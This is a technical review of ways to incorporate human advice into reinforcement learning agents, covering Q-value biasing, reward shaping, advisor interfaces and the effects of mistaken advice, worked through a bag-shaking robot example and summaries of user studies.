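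### What carries over to multiplication

Multiplying a Q-value by m is the same as adding (m − 1)Q(s, a), so a multiplier acts like an approval bonus that depends on the agent's estimate. The general lessons about pessimistic starting values and fading advice should carry over to multipliers, because they depend on how the agent gathers experience. The weights and the size of the gains don't carry over, because an approval model can single out one swing within an action group and can raise a value of zero.

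Q augmentation also changes character when it multiplies. Suppose the agent uses mQ in place of Q for both choosing and updating. Each update then changes mQ by

mα × (target − mQ)

The scaled value mQ behaves like a stored change followed by learning at m times the normal step size. With m = 2 and α = 0.02, the agent corrects mQ at a rate of 0.04. Because mQ approaches the true Q-value, the stored entry Q settles at half the true value. If the program then removes the multiplier, the agent suddenly underestimates the values of the recommended actions by half.

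Multiplicative action biasing avoids this because its multipliers don't compound, so repeated advice has the same limit as a single round. Except when the agent explores, the action it chooses has at least a fifth of the highest Q-value in the state, or at least 60% if the advisor uses only the slight settings. These limits hold however wrong the advice is, although the Q-value estimates may still be wrong.

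### Heuristically accelerated Q-learning

Action biasing is older than the work on approval models. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2004), in *Heuristically accelerated Q-learning*, introduced an agent that uses a heuristic function H(s, a) to influence its choices. Apart from its exploratory moves, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

where ξ sets the influence of the heuristic, and it updates its table by ordinary Q-learning. This is the same rule as action biasing with H in place of Ĥ, except that H can come from a designer's knowledge and doesn't require anyone to train a model.

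One way to set H is to give the recommended action a bonus just large enough to win:

H(s, a) = max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) + η

where η is a small positive number and every other action gets 0. To recommend Y over Z in the example, the bonus is 5 − 3 + η, or slightly more than 2. The designer doesn't need to know the size of the rewards, the rule works for zeros and negative values, and adding 10 to every value leaves it unchanged. It therefore avoids the main problems of both fixed additions and multipliers. It gives up the difference between "slightly" and "significantly", however, because the recommended action always wins while the bonus applies.

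*Accelerating autonomous learning by using heuristic selection of actions* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2008) applied the method to robot navigation and found that even very simple heuristics made learning significantly faster. *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2012) proved convergence and an upper limit on the error in the value estimates for the whole class of methods, and extended the approach to Q(λ) and Sarsa(λ). A designer could therefore build a bag-shaking robot that uses Q(λ) and takes advice only when choosing actions.

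### Turning commands into reward

Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, wanted the advisor's preferences to change the final policy, for example by making a robot take a route its user preferred to the shortest one. Advice that wears off can't do this, so they turned commands into a lasting extra reward.

The advisor recommends either an action in a particular state or a state to go to. The program keeps a running count for each action in a state. If the state has n actions, each recommendation adds n − 1 to the recommended action's count and subtracts 1 from each of the others. If the advisor recommends every action equally often, all the counts end up at zero, on the reasoning that such an advisor probably doesn't know which is best. The agent receives an extra reward for taking an action with a positive count and a penalty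 for taking one with a negative count.

The robot may go round in circles to collect the extra reward. Suppose the goal pays 100, γ is 0.9, and state B has a value of 81 because it is close to the goal. State A is one step further away and has a value of 72.9. The advisor recommends the move from A to B, which now pays an extra reward u. For a robot at B, going back to A and then collecting u is worth 0.9 × (72.9 + u). If u is above 17.1, this exceeds 81, so turning back is worth more than heading for the goal.

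Papudesi and Huber calculated a general limit for the extra reward:

u(s, a) < (1 − γ) Q(s, a) − r(s, a)

where r is the task's own reward. Dividing by 1 − γ makes the reason clearer. If the robot could collect u + r at every step forever, the discounted total would be (u + r)/(1 − γ), and the limit keeps this below the Q-value of pursuing the task. As the count grows, the program brings the extra reward closer to the limit but never lets it reach it. A second limit stops penalties from making every way out of a group of states look worthless.

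They demonstrated the method on a navigation task with a 100 × 100 cell map. Without advice, the robot took the shortest path. After one recommendation it took a different path, and after a second that pointed back the other way, it returned to the shortest path instead of looping. This illustrates the safeguard, but it is a single example, and the limits rely on Q-values that may be far from correct early in learning.

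For the bag-shaking robot, the choice depends on why the advisor says "increase sideways shaking". If the advice is a hint about how to empty the bag faster, the advisor should want the agent to abandon it when the rewards show that it doesn't help. If the advisor prefers sideways shaking for a reason that the task's reward leaves out, such as less strain on the bag, a lasting change to the reward makes more sense.

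### Why the learning algorithm matters

Action biasing doesn't change the update rule, but the agent may still not learn the values of the unadvised policy. Suppose the arm reaches an outer point and receives a reward of 1. The best swing from there has a Q-value of 5, but the advisor's settings lead the arm to make one with a Q-value of 2. With γ = 0.95, the Q-learning target for the previous move is 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75. Sarsa uses the swing the arm makes, so its target is 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9.

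Sarsa's estimate is right for an arm that will always have this advisor. After the advice ends, the estimate is too low until new experience corrects it. With good advice, the estimate can instead be too high, because it reflects how well the advisor usually handles the situation.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves a version of this for agents that a human sometimes overrides. As long as the human leaves the agent enough freedom to keep trying every action, Q-learning still converges to the optimal Q-values, while Sarsa in general does not. In one suitable schedule, the exploration rate and the minimum chance that the agent keeps control both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. Their product shrinks like 1/n, which is slow enough for the agent to try every action infinitely often.

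Sarsa needs only a small repair. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) shows that steering affects its update only through the next action. If the agent would have chosen a but the advice makes it take a′, the correction to the update is

αγ [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

In the example, with α = 0.1, this adds 0.285 to the entry, which is the difference between the two algorithms' updates. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows more generally that a form of Sarsa that updates from the action its own policy would have chosen has the same long-run solution as Q-learning, although it is still on-policy. The long-run solution therefore depends on which next action enters the update.

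Off-policy learning protects Q-learning's value estimates from advice that changes only the agent's actions, but not from advice that changes its table of Q-values. Raising a stored value can change the maximum in the Q-learning target, which then affects the updates of earlier moves.

### The case for stored changes

The same leak can be useful. Suppose that moving from the centre to the Y axis earns no reward but leads to a swing with a Q-value of 4, so the move's own entry is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The arm therefore chooses Z, whose entry is 5. An advisor then significantly increases the Q-values of swings from the outer Y points. If the program stores the change, the swing's value becomes 8 and the target for the move from the centre becomes 7.6. With α = 0.07, the entry for that move passes 5 after six tries if the swing's value stays at 8. The arm then starts moving to Y from the centre, although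 the advisor's command covered only the later swings.

Under action biasing, the command would affect choices only at the outer points. The value of the move from the centre would stay at 3.8 until the arm had gathered better results at the outer points, which a greedy arm might never visit. If the advice changes the stored values instead, bootstrapping can carry it back to earlier states before the rewards arrive. This saves time if the swing is really worth 8, but if it is worth 4, the mistake spreads to states the advisor never mentioned.

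Changing the stored values also works better with the traces in Watkins's Q(λ), which the agent resets after a non-greedy action. When action biasing makes the arm take a swing that the table doesn't rank first, that swing is non-greedy, so the agent resets its traces. If the fifth such swing in a row makes an object fall, only that swing receives credit. Changing the table so that the recommended swings rank first makes them greedy, and the agent can then credit the earlier swings too.

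Finally, changing the stored values requires no second model. The approval methods require someone to train Ĥ and a program that can generalise it to new situations, whereas CQ(λ) needs only the Q-table and a list of action groups. This advantage is smaller if the alternative is to apply the same multipliers when choosing an action, since the program then only has to keep six numbers and a rule for returning each to 1.

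## What should the interface show advisors, and what should it ask of them?

An advisor's interface shows information about the agent, such as its behaviour, score, uncertainty or Q-values, and accepts input, such as ratings, sentences, suggested actions or settings for action groups. A designer can choose what the interface shows separately from what it accepts. For example, the bag-shaking robot's panel has six controls with five options each, which allow 15,625 settings, but the advisor sees no Q-values and has to judge a command's effect by watching the arm.

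One way to compare what interfaces accept is to count the bits in a message, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that a "correct" or "incorrect" rating carries one bit and a choice among n actions carries log₂ n bits. The same formula gives a figure for the panel:

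| Message | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the last action | 2 | 1 |
| Suggestion of one action out of eight | 8 | 3 |
| One setting of the bag-shaking panel | 15,625 | 13.9 |

These figures measure how much information an advisor can send, not how useful it is. An episode in DBbun's simulation has about 50 steps, so an advisor who rated every step would send about 50 bits, more than three times as many as one panel setting carries. But that advisor would have to watch every swing and react immediately.

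### Ratings that people use as suggestions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learner in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Participants sent a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, although the algorithm ignored which object they chose. The researchers described the rewards as feedback and told participants they could not tell Sophie what to do.

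Many people tried to use rewards to guide Sophie's next action anyway. Feedback about an object should concern the last object Sophie used, but eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to that object. A more specific test looked at rewards given to the empty bowl or empty baking tray while Sophie was facing the shelf where they stood. These rewards could only be hints to use the object next, and 15 of the 18 people gave them. Thomaz and Breazeal later added the separate guidance channel that improved learning.

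The bag-shaking panel, by contrast, accepts guidance but not ratings. An advisor who is pleased with the last shake might choose "increase" for everything, which the program can't interpret as praise. A separate "that was good" button could prevent this, even if the program only recorded the presses.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards in Sophie's kitchen were positive. Most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of their session, when Sophie was still performing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped sending negative rewards because they saw no reaction to them. If advisors also prefer "increase" to "decrease", that preference could help the bag-shaking robot, because a greedy agent corrects a wrongly raised Q-value much more easily than a wrongly lowered one. But the preference may not carry over,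 because a command to increase a movement is not praise.

Participants also changed how they taught as they learned what worked. They gave more rewards per action as the session went on, and several said they had realised the rewards were helping. Many tried the object rewards early but stopped because, as they correctly observed, these "did not seem to be working".

An advisor using the bag-shaking panel might likewise give up on a working control, because slight commands often have no visible effect at first.

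### Rating the last action or suggesting the next

Bignold and colleagues compared ratings with suggestions on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from Knox and Stone's experiments. Their participants were 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. Ten rated the car's last action, and each rating added 1 to the car's reward or subtracted 1. The other ten suggested "left" or "right" for the next action, and the car always took the suggested action. Participants initially had half a second to respond at each step and could adjust this limit.

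| Measure | Suggestions compared with ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps with advice | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Accuracy of advice | About twice as high | Below 0.001 |
| How well people felt the car followed their advice | Higher | 0.115 |

Bignold and colleagues treated all four differences as significant, but they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of the last result. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the differences in number of steps and accuracy are significant. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

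Their explanation for it is delay. The best action in Mountain Car is usually the same from one step to the next, so a suggestion that arrives one step late is probably still right. A late rating, however, applies to a different action from the one the person judged. If an untrained car picks at random among three actions, one of which is right, even a perfect judge whose ratings all arrive one step late will be correct only

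(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9

of the time, or about 56%. Delay alone could therefore explain most of a twofold gap in accuracy. The advantage of suggestions may be much smaller when the advisor has time to think, as with the bag-shaking robot, where one set of commands covers a whole episode.

The students also heard the solution before they began, so they could give correct suggestions just by naming the direction the car was already moving. Someone advising on how to shake an unfamiliar bag has no such rule, and may find it easier to recognise a good shake than to recommend one.

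Participants in this experiment could give advice or stay silent, whereas the bag-shaking robot asks for advice. Bignold and colleagues mention earlier work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions from the learner frustrated and bored human teachers, some of whom said they had lost track of what they were teaching. The robot asks at most once per episode, but about 120 requests in a simulated run might still have this effect, especially if the advisor's answer never changes.

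### Advice that keeps working for a while

An advisor who has to repeat "right" at every step will soon tire of it. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), the agent keeps following a spoken direction for a set number of steps, much as a moving object keeps going until friction stops it. The designer calculates this number by multiplying how many seconds the advice should last by the agent's steps per second. For example, at two steps per second, the agent follows three-second advice for six steps.

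The agent also records the advised action for every state it passes through during those steps. Whenever it returns to one of these states, it takes the recorded action unless the person has replaced it with new advice. In other states, it chooses actions with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value. Rewards continue to update these estimates, but the agent follows the recorded advice even when the estimates favor another action.

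Krening and Feigh tested the agent in a game where it had to find an injured person and carry them to an exit while avoiding radiation. In a simulation where each command lasted five steps, the agent needed only "down" followed by "right" to finish in 10 steps, with a reward of 102 in every episode. Four commands took it along a safer route in 12 steps, with a reward of 100. An ordinary learner would eventually abandon the safer route because it earns less. Krening and Feigh see keeping to that route as an advantage, because the agent does the task the way its user wants.

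They then asked 24 people aged 18 to 62 to train two agents each, half starting with one agent and half with the other. The Newtonian agent responded to "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other agent learned from comments on its past actions, using the policy-shaping method that Cederborg and colleagues tested on Pac-Man. People could phrase these comments freely, as in "That's great", and software classified them as positive or negative.

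The Newtonian agent earned more reward, finished in fewer steps and needed less training time. People also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. The number of inputs did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.26).

This comparison can't show how much persistence contributed. The agents also differed in whether people suggested actions or judged them, in how many words the software had to interpret, and in whether the agent always obeyed. A fairer test of persistence would compare two Newtonian agents, one that follows each command for five steps and one that follows it for one.

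The participants' explanations are more useful for designing a panel. According to Krening and Feigh, people were frustrated when they felt powerless or couldn't tell how the agent used their input, when the instructions were complicated, and when the agent didn't respond immediately. The participants did not mention reward or training time.

The bag-shaking panel is simple, and its commands can last for many episodes. However, it gives advisors little immediate response when a command fails to change the greedy action.

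### How a sentence changes a Q-value

Buttons and sliders limit advisors to the options a designer has thought of. Advisors can express far more in sentences, but a program has to turn each sentence into a change in values or actions.

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, avoided most of the difficulties of ordinary language by having the advisor write in a simple programming language. The advisor watches the agent and can make suggestions at any time. A lecture from Kansas State University (2000) gives an example from a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east and then north.

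The learner is a neural network that estimates Q-values. The program turns the rule into extra units in the network, which activate when both conditions hold and raise the value of moving east. Further training can then adjust these units like the rest of the network. Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice significantly increased the expected reward regardless of when in training the advisor gave it, and that later advice could increase the reward further.

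Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, worked towards accepting advice in ordinary English. Their agents were three simulated footballers trying to keep the ball from two opponents on a 20 × 20 metre field. The Q-value of holding or passing the ball estimated how long the team would keep possession.

One piece of advice was to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres. In the formal language, this becomes a rule that adds 2.0 to the value of holding whenever a circle around the player contains no opponents. If the learned values are 9 for holding and 10 for passing, the advice raises holding to 11, and the player keeps the ball. If holding is really worth only 9, the learner gradually lowers its own estimate from 9 to 7, so the total returns to 9 and the player passes again. This is Q augmentation with a fixed bonus,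 and the agent can unlearn the advice without anyone withdrawing it.

In five runs with this advice and five without, the advised team consistently kept the ball longer, although it did not learn faster. Kuhlmann and colleagues had written the advice themselves after watching the players. They tested the translation from English separately, using sentences that matched 500 formal instructions. The translation was completely correct for about a third of new sentences and mostly correct for most of the others. They showed that a formal rule can help, but not that an untrained person could produce the same effect by speaking.

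"If no opponent is within 8 metres" is also more precise than most people's advice. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a Mario game. They all talked about objects, as in "jump on enemies", and none gave a number for a distance, position or speed. This supports the idea behind the bag-shaking panel, whose commands name visible movements and require no numbers.

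Their method, object-focused advice, links an action to a type of object. If the advice is to jump right at enemies, the program gives this action a temporary value of +2,000, far more than any reward in the game. A warning against an action gives it −2,000. Each time an enemy appears in a new position relative to Mario, the agent follows the advice a set number of times, such as 25, in addition to its usual exploration, and updates its ordinary Q-values from the results. The program then removes the temporary value, and the agent keeps following the advice only if the rewards support it.

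When several objects are on the screen, the program adds up their values for each action. In the researchers' example, the advisor recommends walking right to reach coins and jumping right at enemies, and warns against moving left near coins and walking right into enemies. With one coin and one enemy in view, the totals are:

| Action | Coin | Enemy | Total with advice | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
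| Jump right | 0 | +2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Walk right | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 |

The agent starts by jumping right, which is sensible. But the advice ranks walking right above moving left because every warning has the same weight. Experience reverses this order, because running into an enemy reduces the reward much more than missing a coin does.

After 400 rounds of training, an agent with the best participant's advice fell into about 16% of the chasms it met, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. This is the best result from only five participants, so it shows what good advice can achieve rather than how much a typical advisor would help.

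Krening and colleagues also found that the way they asked for advice affected the advice they got. They first let people explain the game freely, then asked them to complete a spoken sentence using the template "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action". The number of usable instructions rose from 19 to 27, but almost all the answers were "jump", and jumping straight up eventually loses the level. Answers became varied again when participants received a written form with pictures of the objects and a list of actions. Nobody had mentioned chasms, the most common cause of death, in the free explanations, but all five people gave advice about them on the form.

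The researchers attribute this result to the mental effort of remembering the objects while fitting an answer into a fixed sentence. They did not measure this effort, and everyone answered in the same order, so other explanations are possible. Still, the result supports using interfaces that display the available choices, as the bag-shaking panel does.

A panel also avoids errors of interpretation. The Mario program used software that detects positive and negative language to separate advice from warnings. At first, it classified only 56% of the free explanations correctly, partly because useful advice often contained words such as "shooting", which the software treated as negative. Analysing the clauses of negative sentences separately raised accuracy to 83%. The remaining errors can reverse the advisor's meaning. If the program mistakes "do not walk right into an enemy" for advice to do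 so, the agent will walk into enemies until the trial period ends.

### Adjusting a robot that has already learned its task

An advisor may want to change how a robot does a task it already performs well. Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024), in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, built a painting robot for this purpose. It traced a house or a heart by itself while the user controlled the brush's height with one slider and its angle with another.

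The slider positions are extra inputs to the policy, like readings from a sensor, and don't scale Q-values. During training, the program changed these inputs at random, and a second neural network predicted them from the robot's behaviour. The robot earned more reward when the predictions were accurate, so it learned to behave in a recognisably different way at each setting. It also received a penalty whenever it moved away from the next point on the outline. After training, a slider could change the brush stroke immediately, without further learning.

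Sheidlower and colleagues analysed responses from 23 people who each used three interfaces. In one, the user chose a fixed style from six examples before the robot began to paint. In another, the user controlled the height and angle with a joystick while the program guessed the intended style and assisted. The third had the sliders.

| Interface | Users who felt in control |
|---|---|
| Fixed style | 30% |
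| Assisted joystick | 73% |
| Sliders | 82% |

Of the 23 users, 83% preferred the sliders to the fixed styles, but they showed no clear preference between the sliders and the joystick. The fixed styles were much less mentally demanding than either, and they reproduced the shapes most consistently. The sliders were more consistent than the joystick overall, although the joystick was more consistent for the house. Users seem to have accepted the extra effort in return for more control, but a painting is a personal project, and someone who inspects dangerous bags all day might choose differently.

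Each position on a slider also means the same thing every time, so a user who dislikes a change can move the slider back. On a panel that stores changes, opposite commands don't quite cancel, and moving the controls back can't undo what the agent has learned in the meantime. The bag-shaking panel would behave more like a set of sliders if its multipliers affected only the agent's choice of action.

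To give the painting robot its advantage, its designers had to choose the two adjustable features before training. The bag-shaking panel's designers also have to list action groups, but they can change the list without retraining the agent.

### Showing the agent's score or its uncertainty

All these interfaces let the advisor watch the agent, but they don't show how well it is learning or what it is unsure about. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested displays of both. Participants used approval and disapproval buttons to train an agent to play Tetris, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. This agent always chose the action with the highest predicted approval and did not use the game's score.

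The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed data from the 51 who took part properly. Participants could train their agent as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

| Extra display | Participants | Button presses compared with no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
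|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both displays led people to give significantly more feedback. According to the abstract, only the performance display improved the agent, but the final scores don't establish this, because neither group's score differed significantly from that of the group with no display (p = 0.27 for performance and 0.24 for uncertainty). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of display affects the quality of training.

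Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to improve whatever the chart measured. Their uncertainty score was a weighted average of the distances from the current state to the three most similar states that had already received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If those distances are 2, 4 and 10, the score is

0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.8

Once the person gives feedback in the current state, that state enters the list at a distance of 0 and the 10 drops out. The score falls to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2, whether the feedback was right or wrong. The display therefore rewarded people for pressing a button in unfamiliar situations, even when they had no useful advice. Consistent with this explanation, the uncertainty group spread its feedback over a wider range of positions, and the members who concentrated their feedback on a narrower range had better agents.

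The bag-shaking robot already calculates its recent success rate, so showing this to the advisor would be easy. But it could encourage bad advice. A single quick drop can make an episode a success in DBbun's simulation, so an advisor trying to raise the rate might come to favour quick first drops over emptying the bag. It would be better to show the number of objects emptied and the time taken, because inspectors care about these.

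### Should the advisor see the Q-values?

*An Augmented Reality Platform for Introducing Reinforcement Learning to K-12 Students* (Zhang, Akai-Nettey et al., 2021) describes an app that overlays a robot's Q-table on the real world. Students point a phone or tablet at a small Lego robot as it searches a 3 × 3 grid for treasure. Arrows on the grid show the possible moves, greener for higher Q-values and redder for lower ones, and the colours change as the robot learns. Students can also replace the robot's reward with their own and turn the robot to show it where to go next.

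Another view shows how often the robot has tried each move, which helps users decide where it needs more training. An advisor to the bag-shaking robot could use the same information. A low Q-value for sideways shaking may be due to bad luck after two attempts, but after 60 it is much better evidence that the movement doesn't work.

Zhang and colleagues expected that seeing the robot's knowledge would help people teach it. Their paper describes the design and plans for user studies but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether people understand the arrows or give better advice with them. The grid is also an easy case because it needs only 24 arrows, and each points in the direction of its move. The simulated bag-shaking robot has 108 Q-values for swings that differ in starting point, direction, distance and speed, which would be much harder to draw clearly.

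The main reason to hide the Q-table is that the advisor then has less to learn and can keep watching the bag. Even with only two sliders, some users of the painting robot disliked looking back and forth between the screen and the robot. Advisors who see Q-values may also be tempted to correct individual numbers, which they usually don't know enough to do.

The main reason to show advisors more than the arm is that its behaviour can be a poor guide to what a command did. An advisor who sees only the arm can't tell whether a slight increase needs repeating, whether it had no effect because the Q-values are still zero, or whether the control is broken.

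A panel could solve this problem without displaying Q-values or requiring the advisor to know what they are. Before the advisor confirms a command, the program can use information it already has to calculate the command's immediate effect and describe it in terms of movements, such as "Z is still the preferred axis; two more slight increases would change it to Y." For zero values, the message could be "This command has no effect yet."

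The preview would describe only the next choice, since later rewards may reverse it. It could also create the problem that Li and colleagues suspected in their uncertainty display. An advisor who sees that two more increases are needed may keep pressing until Y comes first, even if they meant only a slight hint.

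## What happens when the advice is wrong?

Kartoun and colleagues' robot learned, without advice, to empty a bag by shaking it sideways. In a 2010 paper on the physics of the bag's knot, they wrote that vertical shaking seems the natural choice. They explain the robot's result with a model of which forces help to open the knot and which lock it further.

An advisor who trusted the natural choice would have raised the Q-values for vertical shaking (Z) and lowered those for sideways shaking (Y). There seems to be no published trial of such an advisor, so this example is a calculation. Suppose the true Q-values at the centre are 10 for Y, 5 for X and 3.5 for Z, in proportion to how effective each axis was in DBbun's simulation, and that the robot has already learned them.

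Advice of a significant increase for Z and a significant decrease for Y changes the values to 7 for Z, 5 for X and 4 for Y, so a greedy arm starts moving along Z. With α = 0.02 and fixed targets, the value of Z drops below 5 after 42 moves. The arm then switches to X and stays there, earning half of what it would along Y. If the arm explores with ε = 0.1, it needs about 300 visits to the centre before the value of Y exceeds that of X.

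The robot's requests for help make the problem worse, because poor results make it ask again and the advisor repeats the same commands. The robot's self-test detects poor performance but not whether the advisor is causing it. With DBbun's settings, a robot that kept failing would ask in every episode from the 6th to the 155th, when it would reach the cap of 150 requests. But exploration ends by the 120th episode, so the robot would no longer be trying Y when the bad advice stopped.

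### Slips, false beliefs and advice that is too general

An advisor who knows the right answer may still press the wrong button or react too late. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings.

More advice corrects occasional slips. If an advisor is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 5 answers is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 15 is right 95% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action in some state once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

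More advice does not correct a false belief. Someone convinced that vertical shaking works best may give the same wrong answer 15 times out of 15, and a program that counts answers then assigns the mistake a higher confidence. Only rewards can correct the error, and only if the agent keeps trying the alternatives.

Advice can also be right in some states and wrong in others. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learning became much worse after the researchers added the harmless-looking rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". On the bag-shaking panel, repeating a command can't correct this kind of error, because the controls can't separate the good cases from the bad. Rewards can correct it because the Q-table has a separate entry for each swing.

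An agent can create the same error by reusing good advice too widely. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026), an agent stored each suggestion and reused it in situations that looked similar. This sped up early learning on all four simulated tasks, but later in training on an inverted-pendulum task it could lower the agent's reward. With a simulated four-legged robot, a looser test of similarity helped at first but eventually kept the agent from converging. The advisor was set to be fully accurate, so the problem was probably where the agent applied the advice.

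### How often people give poor advice

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of real corrections. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and took over when they thought it was failing. The researchers judged each takeover by the values that a fully trained agent assigned to the states and actions.

In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up in a worse position than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. People mostly stepped in when progress had stalled, so these figures describe difficult moments. Some apparent errors were simply different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

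The participants steered an arm directly, which requires more precision than choosing an axis, so their error rate is a poor estimate of how often a bag-shaking advisor would be wrong. It is still a good reason not to assume that human advice is correct.

### Policy shaping

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed Advise, a method designed to allow for mistaken advice. After each action, the advisor may label it "right" or "wrong". The program treats the label as evidence about whether the action is correct in that state, rather than converting it into a reward or a Q-value.

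The strength of this evidence depends on the consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. An advisor with C = 1 is never wrong, one with C = 0.5 might as well toss a coin, and one with C = 0 is always wrong. For each state and action, let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before any labels arrived, the probability that it is right is now

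P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, each extra "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2, so the odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. With C = 0.55, the same labels give a probability of only 60%.

The program then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own and rescales the results, as in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man test. Cederborg and colleagues' version allows several actions to be right. Griffith and colleagues assumed that each state has just one right action, so evidence for one action also counts against the others. Their method in effect multiplies the agent's probability for each action by (C/(1 − C))^Δ before rescaling.

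The table applies both versions to the earlier example with Q-values of 4, 3 and 5, a temperature of 1 and C = 0.8:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of labels, Δ | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Agent's own probability | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| P(right) from the labels | 50% | 94% | 20% |
| Final probability if several actions can be right | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Final probability if only one can be right | 13% | 78% | 9% |

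Advice is much more powerful if we assume that only one action is right, but wrong advice is also more dangerous. Suppose a softmax agent has learned the true values of two actions, 10 for Y and 3.5 for Z. At τ = 1, it prefers Y by about 665 to 1. Five wrong approvals of Z multiply the odds of Z by 4⁵ = 1,024, so the agent now prefers Z. Further learning won't change that, because the learned values are already correct.

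If several actions can be right, wrongly discouraging an action is more dangerous than wrongly encouraging one, as it is with multipliers. Approvals can at most double an action's chances compared with an unlabelled one, because P(right) can only rise from 50% to 100%. Disapprovals can lower an action's chances without limit. Five wrong disapprovals of Y cut its chances by a factor of about 500, enough to put X ahead.

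Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, in which the agent's own probabilities that each action is best move closer to 0 or 1 as it gains experience. That experience can eventually outweigh a fixed number of wrong labels, but not necessarily if the advisor keeps adding more.

### Results with fewer and less accurate labels

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated advisors on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road. They varied both C and L, the probability that the advisor labels an action. The table shows total reward over 300 episodes relative to an agent without advice, with Pac-Man first and Frogger second. A value below zero means the advice did harm.

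| Method | L = 1, C = 1 | L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | First reduced case | Second reduced case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.22 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −0.18 / 0.01 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 |

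In one of the reduced cases, every action is labeled but only 55% of the labels are right. In the other, only a tenth of the actions are labeled, all correctly. The paper's column titles and settings don't match on which case is which. Advise did about as well as the unadvised agent or better in both cases, while each of the other methods clearly hurt performance at least once.

A separate test of action biasing on Pac-Man shows more clearly why the weight of advice has to match its reliability. Counting each label as 1,000 points helped when labels were correct 80% of the time (C = 0.8) and the advisor labelled about half the actions (L = 0.5). When labels were correct only 55% of the time (C = 0.55), the same weight made learning far slower than with no advice, even though the advisor labelled every action.

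Advise still needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the labels almost useless, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games. But Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

The accuracy of advice may matter more than its quantity. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied both and found that consistency affected final performance much more than frequency.

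### Human advisors and their silence

In their test with human volunteers, Cederborg and colleagues also used a simulated advisor that knew a winning policy, and they expected it to do better than the people. Everyone judged the same recorded moves, so the scores reflect the quality of the labels:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
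| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
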